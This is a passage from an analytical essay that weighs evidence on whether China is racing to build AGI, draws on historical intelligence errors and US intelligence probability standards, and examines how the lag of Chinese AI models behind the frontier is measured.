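The evidence supports disclosing speakers' interests more strongly than it supports discounting their claims by a fixed amount. A disclosure should be specific enough to show how the speaker would benefit. "OpenAI says the United States must beat China" omits OpenAI's interest, the fact a reader most needs. It takes only a few more words to write "OpenAI, which wants more freedom to train on copyrighted works, says the United States needs that freedom to beat China". Researchers should also name their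 funders, and a foundation that pays for work on export controls should disclose any ties to companies that would benefit from the controls.

The harder a claim is for other people to check, the more it should be discounted for the speaker's motives. If a company publishes a test of a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the company's rivals can repeat the test, so its motives matter little. If the company's chief executive says he has heard about a secret programme, listeners have only his word, and his interest in government funding matters a great deal. A claim deserves extra weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as it would if Nvidia warned that one of its own chips was too dangerous to sell to China.

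Discounting claims because of who gains from them can also become an excuse to ignore people. Abiri teaches at Peking University, and an American lobbyist could use that to dismiss everything he writes about deregulation. Readers benefit from knowing who employs him, but that doesn't affect whether the gap between American and Chinese models fell to two per cent.

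## Is the Chinese government racing to build AGI?

Advocates of restraint and supporters of plain warnings disagree about whether China's government is trying to build AGI before the United States does. On the public evidence, it probably isn't. Chinese leaders treat AI as a national priority and fund some research whose stated goal is AGI, but nobody has found a crash programme with a deadline, a huge budget and priority access to the country's best chips.

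People often answer this question with evidence about the wrong actor. The central government has plans, state bodies provide funding, company leaders have their own ambitions, and the armed forces want weapons. Shanghai now has an "AGI Bar", but that is evidence only that the term is fashionable. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone who asks how seriously China takes AGI to first define AGI and specify who they mean by "China".

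### What the central government plans

In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the AI+ Initiative. Transformer calls it China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI and reports that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Officials want to spread AI through the economy, as they did with the internet under a similar plan in 2015. The initiative's main targets are for adoption, with AI devices and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in wide use by 2027 and almost everywhere by 2030. A government racing to AGI would be more likely to set targets for what its best model can do.

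Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its "economic, political and social goals, five years from now". The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates AI policy, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country gains much more from using electricity widely than from having the first power station.

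China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, mentions AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to do so. However, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". As *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out, that is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The promise has no deadline, budget or preferred method, and it closely resembles a phrase about "exploring new paths toward AGI" that the city of Beijing used in 2023. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that the plan focuses on getting AI into use across the economy.

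Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, makes the most detailed case for the opposite view. He argues that Chinese leaders see frontier research and wide adoption as two halves of one strategy, so their enthusiasm for adoption doesn't show that they are indifferent to AGI. This is fair, since a government can both put AI in factories and fund more ambitious research. He also cites President Xi Jinping's calls for breakthroughs in basic theory, a goal that goes beyond factory software.

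Johnson is less convincing when he writes that the AI+ Initiative made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. The passages he quotes are about AI agents, scientific models and an "intelligent economy", and none of them uses the Chinese term for AGI, so the connection is his own inference. He also treats a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 as a tacit endorsement of AGI, but *China's AI Strategy*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, cites the same session while arguing that Chinese policymakers care far more about near-term adoption.

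### What the Chinese term for AGI means

In the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, the last four characters mean "artificial intelligence" and the first two, 通用, mean "general-purpose" or "in general use". Transformer therefore suggests "general-purpose artificial intelligence" as a more direct translation. A chatbot that translates, writes code and summarises reports is general-purpose in this sense, even if it falls short of what English speakers usually mean by AGI.

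The Politburo used the term in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when it stressed the development of 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (2025) presents a debate about this and other evidence between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to build AGI, and a "Skeptic". The Believer argues that everyone was talking about human-level AI at the time, so the leaders must have discussed it too. The Skeptic replies that state media usually explain important announcements. A couple of months after the meeting, an article about it in the party newspaper People's Daily contrasted "specialised" AI with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that could do several tasks.

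Other official uses also favour the modest translation. In December 2023 more than 300 teams took part in a national competition in Anhui province for applications of 通用人工智能. The organisers must have meant something closer to large language models, because AGI doesn't exist and teams couldn't have entered applications of it. Johnson nonetheless presents the competition as a step towards AGI. In June 2025 the industry ministry discussed 通用 models alongside models for particular industries, where 通用 plainly meant "general-purpose".

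AGI has been a goal in China's national plans for nine years or for a few months, depending on how people translate one phrase. Johnson quotes a line about "general artificial intelligence" from the 2017 AI plan, and the Chinese text contains the same six characters. But he then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term, and Trivium China dates the term's first appearance in an important national document to 2026.

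A single dramatic word in a translation can also mislead readers. Johnson reports that Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, but elsewhere in the article he translates the same Chinese phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". The Chinese phrase refers to getting in early, and nothing in it corresponds to "decisive". An American reader who has heard of a "decisive strategic advantage" could easily think Xi meant that.

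But "general-purpose AI" is sometimes the wrong translation. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has the same six characters in its name, and its researchers want to build agents with core human mental abilities. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily about a transition from "weak AI to strong AI", a phrase that is harder to read as referring to chatbots. Translators need to consider who is using the term and what the rest of the document is about. When that doesn't settle the meaning, a writer can give both translations.

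### What the state pays for

State-backed research institutes are better evidence of interest in AGI than any slogan. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with support from the city of Beijing and the Ministry of Science and Technology, and openly aims to build AGI. Much of the English-language research on such institutes comes from William Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined scientific papers and found a significant body of work on technologies that could lead to AGI. It concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

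Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) go further in *Wuhan's AI Development*, writing that the United States and China are in a race to build AGI, and that China's national government shares this goal with its companies and institutes. Their main example is Wuhan, where two groups of state-funded researchers work in the same technology zone. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei are developing a large model and supplying AI services to local firms. A group from Peking University, with Zhu as chief scientist, is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could try out policies. The developers hope that AI will become more general by learning from this activity.

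This shows that the Chinese state pays able scientists to pursue AGI, but not that it is in a hurry. Many of the projects also have ordinary uses. Zhu has said that the simulator could help manage very large cities, for example by monitoring people's movements, and a government might pay for that even if it thought AGI was impossible.

The funding is also small for a race. ChinaTalk reports that China spent about $300 million on the "AI megaproject" that followed its 2017 plan, and divided the money among dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo's statement in 2023, the industry ministry made 通用人工智能 a focus of a new funding round, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 advanced chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of about 100,000.

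In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China announced a five-year, 1 trillion yuan programme to support the whole AI industry, which some people count as a sign of a race. The programme is worth about $28 billion a year, in forms such as loans, bonds and insurance, and also covers robotics, biological manufacturing and new materials. By comparison, the backers of Stargate, an American data centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year. The bank's chairman made computing centres a priority, so some of the money could support advanced models.

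Computing power is the best test of whether the state is trying to copy the American route to AGI, training ever larger models on ever more chips. Transformer reports no concerted move by the government to centralise computing power. According to one estimate that ChinaTalk cites, China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but they were spread across many smaller ones that often stood partly idle. US export controls explain some of the chip shortage, but not why a government racing to build AGI would leave so many of its country's chips scattered.

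The missing chip clusters are strong evidence against an American-style race in China, but weaker evidence against an attempt to build AGI by another route. BIGAI has chosen not to build very large language models. Zhu believes that AGI will have to learn by acting in the physical world or a realistic simulation, and that it can do so with much less data. *China’s Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents state support for this approach, known as embodied AI. A government that put its faith in Zhu's method would have less reason to collect chips in one place. But state support for embodied AI is ambiguous evidence of a race to AGI, because China also has good commercial reasons to want better robots.

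### What company leaders want

Several heads of Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI." Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, talked about research on superintelligence and an "aim to lead the world". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in early 2025 that AGI was his company's ultimate goal. By September, Johnson reports, Wu was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

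Other executives have been more doubtful. Baidu's Robin Li said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there. The ambitious companies also have much less money than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to spend 380 billion yuan on computing over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each spent at least three times that in 2024.

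In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argues that the companies are competing in other races, over efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines, because of both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI explains that spreading AI through the economy suits China, which has fewer advanced chips and less capital but a strong industrial base, plenty of data from particular industries and many competent engineers. On both accounts, companies make these choices partly out of necessity, so the choices could change if chips became plentiful.

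The ambitions of company leaders are weak evidence about the government. Premier Li Qiang and Xi both met Liang after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. ChinaTalk notes that the meeting with Li was supposedly about the government's annual work report, in which the government later promised wide use of large AI models and AI-enabled phones and computers. If Liang asked for a national AGI project, he did not get one. The government also asserts its authority over founders. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how the government barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated Meta's purchase of the firm, and then blocked the deal.

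Sceptics about a race sometimes make an uneven comparison between a government's strategy and the aims of private companies. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), for example, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. At the company level, DeepSeek and OpenAI want much the same thing, though OpenAI has far more money to pursue it.

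The gap in ambition may also be closing. The blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, though Wu's remarks show that there are exceptions.

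### What the military seeks

China's armed forces want AI for what their planners call "intelligentised" warfare. According to Janes, a defence intelligence company, the 2026 Five-Year Plan makes this a priority and emphasises AI, uncrewed and autonomous systems, and information networks. These military uses don't require AGI. A drone that finds its own target is dangerous even if it can't write a legal brief or design a drug. So although the plan is good evidence of competition in military AI, it is poor evidence of a race to AGI.

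The military is also the actor the public knows least about. A defence laboratory would have more reason than a university to hide work on AGI. Some facilities serve both military and civilian users. Hannas and his colleagues note that the Wuhan Supercomputing Center provides computing for national defence as well as for gene sequencing. This shows that the armed forces could use civilian computers for advanced AI, but not that they do.

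### The 2024 call for an American Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Much of the evidence that people now cite for a Chinese race did not yet exist. DeepSeek had not released R1, the Bank of China had not announced its programme, and the AI+ Initiative and the new Five-Year Plan were still to come. The public record consisted mainly of the 2017 plan, the Politburo's ambiguous phrase, some local schemes, the research institutes and the ambitions of company founders. This was enough to justify watching China closely, but not to show that Beijing had its own Manhattan Project.

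The journalist Garrison Lovely responded that month with an essay called *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race*, which Rendall and colleagues cite when discussing how interested groups exaggerate foreign threats. The title implies that there was no race already, and the record of Chinese policy in 2024 supports Lovely on this. The title also implies that the hawks' own proposals could start a race, which advocates of restraint have long warned about.

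Lovely's criticism applies less to a more cautious version of the proposal. The commission could have argued that AGI might arrive soon, that China might decide to pursue it, and that a large American programme would take years to build. That argument would need evidence about how fast AI was advancing and how China might react, but it would not need to claim that China was already racing.

### Are Chinese safety statements public relations?

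Reassuring claims about China deserve the same scrutiny as alarming ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, compiled statements from China in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). *Promising Signals* quotes Xi telling a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that the world must "forestall loss of control" of AI, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warning the World Economic Forum about "reckless competition among countries", and China's ambassador to the United Nations saying people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI concludes that China has consistently signalled willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017.

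Sceptics answer that this is public relations. Governments routinely make agreeable statements at international events, and China gives up nothing by making them. Many of the speakers in the collection were addressing foreigners. Even real domestic rules would not show that China wanted a treaty. A country can similarly regulate its nuclear power stations strictly without wanting to give up its nuclear weapons.

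MIRI's selection also shares a weakness with many alarming accounts in that it groups different people under the name "China". Four of its 12 entries mention Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has signed open letters about the dangers of AI. His concern appears sincere, but he does not decide government policy. None of the official statements commits China to slowing its AI development. The most specific official commitment is Xi's agreement with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

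Chinese officials may also mean something different by "safety", as their political tests of new models suggest. Wang argues that ideological control and regime security are central to Beijing's idea of safety. She adds that the government deletes criticism and has crushed independent organisations, so outsiders can infer little about what Chinese people think from the lack of open disagreement.

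We can test the public relations theory by checking whether officials say the same things at home. In July Xi called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under control. In October the party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines to Chinese agencies that called for the same three things, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. The repetition suggests that Xi's words were more than public relations for foreign guests. But the guidelines also promoted wider use of AI and faster breakthroughs in important technologies, and they left the agencies to write detailed rules.

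In mid-November an article in Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It is better evidence than a speech at Davos because the journal's main readers are party officials. Some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The article did not call for slowing down, and some people may read it as the journal's own opinion.

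Officials sometimes dismiss foreign warnings while issuing similar ones. In a safety framework published in September, the same month as the foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark, Beijing warned of AI's "self-accelerating trend" and asked whether this could exceed human control, according to Mint's *AI race*. Beijing also published the framework in English, which suggests that it was partly meant for foreigners. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, drew a different lesson from the American warnings, saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could feel the risks too.

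People should be equally sceptical of conciliatory and competitive official rhetoric. In ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer dismisses Ding's promise not to engage in "unrestrained international competition" as diplomacy, but treats Gao's description of AI as a "commanding height" in great power competition as a real sign of intent. A sceptic can easily make the opposite mistake. A safety statement can't show whether a government is racing, because a government may fear losing control of a technology and still want to have it first. The evidence since July makes it reasonable to believe that some Chinese leaders worry about AI escaping control, but it doesn't show that they would accept limits on their own developers.

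### Signs that would settle the matter

ChinaTalk suggests looking for a radical centralisation of resources together with a new tone in public statements. The clearest sign of centralisation would be an order to Alibaba, Tencent and other companies to give their chips to a single AGI project. A very large state data centre would be weaker evidence, because it might only run chatbots for millions of users. More money for Chinese chip factories would also be weaker evidence, because the government wants the factories for economic and military reasons anyway.

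A national plan that defined 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") as AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, and set a date for building it, would be stronger evidence of a race to build AGI than another mention of the term. So would a decision by China's leaders to name someone to run the project and give it a budget. Xi has praised the "two bombs, one satellite" programme, under which China built nuclear weapons and launched its first satellite, but he has not organised AGI research in that way.

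Secrecy would be another warning sign. China's leading developers publish many of their methods and release open-weight models. If several of them stopped doing so at about the same time, and their best researchers disappeared from conferences, a state project would become a more likely explanation. A single company might stop only because it wanted to charge for its models.

Evidence against a race would have to show the government giving something up. In 2023 Baidu waited months for permission to release its chatbot ERNIE to the public, which shows that officials will slow a company down, but the rules involved were largely about political content. Much stronger evidence would be regulators holding back a model because they feared losing control of it, or Beijing letting foreign inspectors check how it used its largest data centres.

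A secret programme could escape most of these tests, at least for a while. It would still need chips, electricity and scarce researchers, and these would become harder to hide as it grew. A small group with a new method would leave fewer traces. Intelligence agencies may know more than the public, but an official who relies on classified evidence can at least say which of these signs the agencies have seen.

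## How accurate past claims about rivals' capabilities have been

Intelligence agencies have sometimes reported weapons that a rival did not have, and sometimes missed weapons that it did have. People who warn about China tend to cite the missed weapons, while advocates of restraint tend to cite the false alarms. Three American cases, two of overstatement and one of understatement, show how such errors happen.

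### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In August 1958, US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

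By September 1961 the agencies had photographs from the first spy satellites, and they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even that was too high, since the Soviet Union had only about four of the missiles in service, fewer than the United States had.

American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force because they assumed that the government would build as many missiles as its factories could produce. Soviet planners instead made very few of their clumsy first missile and waited for a better one. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts could not rule out missiles elsewhere. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which stood to receive new missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. Fear of a missile gap helped to justify an American build-up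 that reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then greatly enlarged its own force.

### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from making or keeping such weapons. It then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other civilian products.

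After an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. But American intelligence badly underestimated how large and advanced the programme was. It employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

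Satellite photographs were little help because a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes biological weapons. The treaty also had no system of inspections. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had limited military use, and some analysts assumed that Soviet generals would agree. Outside experts made mistakes too. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found plausible the Soviet claim that contaminated meat had caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk, but he later led the team that traced them to a leak from a military laboratory.

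### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They expressed high confidence in several of their conclusions without explaining why. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Inspectors then searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear programme.

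Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile laboratories. Analysts also read Iraq's evasiveness towards inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons, so the inspectors' failure to find any could not change their minds. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than intelligence agencies had believed, and analysts did not want to underestimate Saddam Hussein again.

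### Why three cases cannot give a rate

Agencies overstated the threat in two of these three cases, but this does not establish how often they do so in general. People remember these cases because the errors were large and had serious consequences, and a different three could show mostly underestimates. To calculate a real rate, a researcher would need to check all the agencies' estimates against later evidence, including the unremarkable ones that proved correct, but many of those estimates are still secret.

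Even a complete list of known errors would be biased, because a false alarm is usually easier to expose than a missed threat. Inspectors could search Iraq and find no stockpiles. If Pasechnik had not defected, the Soviet biological weapons programme might have stayed hidden for years longer, and historians would not have known that it had been understated.

Of the three errors, the one about Iraq did the most known harm, since it helped to start a war that killed well over 100,000 people. The Soviet error might have been worse if anyone had used the weapons. The harm an error does depends largely on how people act on it. A false alarm about a Chinese laboratory might lead only to an extra month of checks on chip exports, or it might persuade an American company to skip its safety tests. So history doesn't justify a general habit of understating or overstating threats.

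Knowing why these claims were wrong is more useful than knowing how often they were, because the same errors can recur in claims about AI. Predicting a country's AI models from its chip count is like predicting its missiles from its factory count. Data centres, like vaccine plants, have civilian and military uses. A rumour from one well-placed person is as hard to check now as it was in 2002.

### The rules in Directive 203

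After Iraq and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a law that required regular checks on how intelligence reports express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, put the resulting rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), replaced one from 2007.

Its best-known rule gives fixed meanings to words of probability. The problem is much older than Iraq. *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent, describes an estimate from 1951 that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Analysts who follow the Directive must instead choose from this list:

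| Term | Permitted alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" here means a probability of 55% to 80%, which is weaker than many readers would guess. The NSA, CISA and the FBI wrote that China's government was "likely" aware of distillation by Chinese companies. If they used the word in this sense, they left a 20% to 45% chance that it was not aware.

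Analysts must also distinguish confidence from likelihood. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and confidence reflects how good the evidence is for that judgement. Someone who knows nothing about a coin can call heads a roughly even chance with low confidence, while someone who has tossed it a thousand times can say the same with high confidence. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers would confuse them.

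Analysts must also describe their sources, including how the source knew, what motives or biases it may have, how old the information is and whether somebody may be trying to deceive them. They must separate evidence from assumptions and explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. They must consider other explanations, name signs that would change their judgement, and tell readers when it has changed. A report on Iraq that followed these rules would have had to consider whether Saddam was evasive for some reason other than hidden weapons.

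Under the rules, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and they should deliver their work in time for someone to act on it. Supporters of plain warnings would want both.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, calls the scale "restrictive and cumbersome". Its author remembers debates about whether something was likely or very likely when the reader needed only a rough answer, and thinks the best intelligence often reaches an official in a quick email or phone call. The complaint is fair for conversations between people who know each other, but a public claim about China reaches strangers who can't ask the author what "likely" meant.

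To see how the rules would work for AI, imagine an analyst in October 2024 who doubted that any Chinese company would soon match o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model. The analyst could have written:

"A Chinese company is unlikely to match o1 before July 2025. We have low confidence in this judgement, which rests mainly on estimates of how many advanced chips Chinese companies own. We assume that matching o1 would take about as much computing power as OpenAI used. If a method exists that needs less, a company could match o1 much sooner. An early version with similar test scores would be the first sign."

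DeepSeek released such an early version that November and the full R1 model in January 2025. The analyst's judgement would have looked poor but not absurd, because events with a probability of 20–45% happen fairly often. More importantly, the reader would have known in November to reconsider the judgement.

### Did China spend three times as much?

In 2023 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold its services to the Pentagon, warned a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, Transformer reports. His claim could refer to spending by governments, armed forces or whole economies, and each reading would have to be checked against different figures.

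Some of the most careful public work on government spending came from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. In provisional findings from 2019, its researchers estimated that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018. They had only low to moderate confidence in that figure, but were more confident that the total was not in the tens of billions. They thought it was roughly in line with planned US government spending for 2020, which is far from a three-to-one ratio.

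In a separate 2021 study, CSET's researchers used Chinese military purchasing records to estimate that the People's Liberation Army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which they considered comparable to American military spending on AI. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. To spend three times the 2024 figure, China's military would have needed an AI budget of about $5.4 billion, more than three times CSET's estimate.

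CSET's figures could be too low. The researchers relied on public records, which leave out secret projects, and Chinese spending may have grown by the time Wang testified. Their 2019 estimate covered only research and development, not subsidies for factories and data centres. A dollar also buys more engineers' time in China than in California. Wang might have found a three-to-one ratio between the two governments by defining spending broadly enough, but he would have had to state that definition and apply it to American spending too.

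If he meant whole economies, the ratio is probably reversed, because American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The comparison leaves out very large Chinese companies such as Alibaba, but they also spend far less than their American counterparts.

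Wang's claim therefore lacks support on the first two readings and is probably wrong on the third. A lawmaker who wanted to compare military budgets could have said, "CSET estimated in 2021 that China's armed forces were spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as ours." Similar spending is still a reason to take Chinese military AI seriously.

### How people misjudged Chinese laboratories before R1

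Claims about Chinese models erred in the other direction. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national commission that warned about China's progress, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead in AI, which he called an eternity in his field. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Chinese language models lagged well behind American ones and depended heavily on American research, so the United States could regulate its own companies without giving China the lead.

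Many people who wanted stricter rules on AI found this reassuring. It answered the most common objection to slowing down, which may be one reason they did not examine it more closely.

Schmidt overestimated the American lead even at the time he described it. Epoch AI later calculated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. By December 2024, before R1 appeared, Schmidt was saying that China had caught up remarkably in six months.

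R1 then made the error obvious to everyone else. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, the updated R1 of May 2025 scores about the same as o1, which OpenAI had released in full the previous December. This suggests a lag of about five months.

The doubters had good evidence that Chinese companies were short of chips, but they gave too little weight to what clever engineers could do with the chips they had. In 2024 they assumed from the shortage that no rival to o1 would arrive soon. This was the opposite of the missile gap mistake of the 1950s, when analysts inferred missiles from the means to build them. Some observers also watched the famous Chinese technology companies and paid little attention to DeepSeek, a small laboratory that had grown out of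 a hedge fund.

In 2025 some members of the AI safety community began to criticise their own side for making inaccurate claims about rivals. In one online argument, a critic complained that people had confidently described the Chinese Communist Party as scared of AI, and that others had made decisions based on such expectations. The critic mainly wanted to know whether the community could work out where the failed prediction had come from and learn from it, and found the replies defensive.

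The self-criticism was healthy, but DeepSeek's R1 proved only that one company could build an excellent model. It did not prove that the Chinese Communist Party was unafraid of AI. People who treated the two predictions as one risked replacing one unsupported belief about Beijing with another.

Others overcorrected on capability, moving within weeks from saying that China was years behind to saying that it had caught up. Both claims were wrong. As the second spread in January 2025, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older.

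### One model, two verdicts

Something similar happened in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its claim about the two countries largely on this one model. Its evidence came from Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In Arena's broader ranking of text answers, it finished ahead of Anthropic's previous flagship and cost 40% less.

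Within days, the British and American government testing institutes published a different result. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model "significantly below" the most recent leading models at cyberattacks. One test measured how far a model could get towards exploiting each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels. It still did better than any earlier open-weight model.

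Both results can be right, but readers would think the American lead had disappeared if they saw only the Axios headline, or that it was still large if they saw only the cyber results.

### What "months behind" measures

Researchers have calculated the N in "China is N months behind" in several ways. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day up to 28 May, the researchers found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than that day's top open-weight model. The gap was the number of days between the two dates.

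"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard. Scores on the index are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the average gap grew to six months.

Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.6, shows the difference. It scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. On outright scores, that put it above GPT-5 (150.0), released eight months earlier, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. Under the generous test, the uncertainty is wide enough that K2.6 could plausibly count as level with Gemini 3 Pro too.

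Epoch compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep to themselves, so neither the four-month nor the six-month figure is a gap between countries. Some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, and some American models are open-weight, including versions of Google's Gemma. The best open-weight models of that period were Chinese and the best closed ones were American, so the figure gives a rough idea of the national gap. But if Meta or Google released the best open-weight model, the measured gap would shrink without any change in China.

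In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a narrower comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's model matched one released five months earlier.

AISI also ran the models through simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a model almost seven months older, which set the upper end of AISI's range of four to seven months. DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was released seven months before it and was not among the best at hacking at the time. The range therefore slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek was, although AISI treats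 the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

AISI warned that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from these results. It also said the results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the big jumps in hacking ability that two American models had made in April. Yet NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, opened its report on the study by saying that Chinese models were catching up with America's best systems, and gave the figure of four to seven months with no mention of hacking. Readers could easily take the figure as a measure of Chinese AI in general.

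CAISI (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, came closest to comparing countries. It compared the best publicly released American and Chinese models in five subjects: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models.

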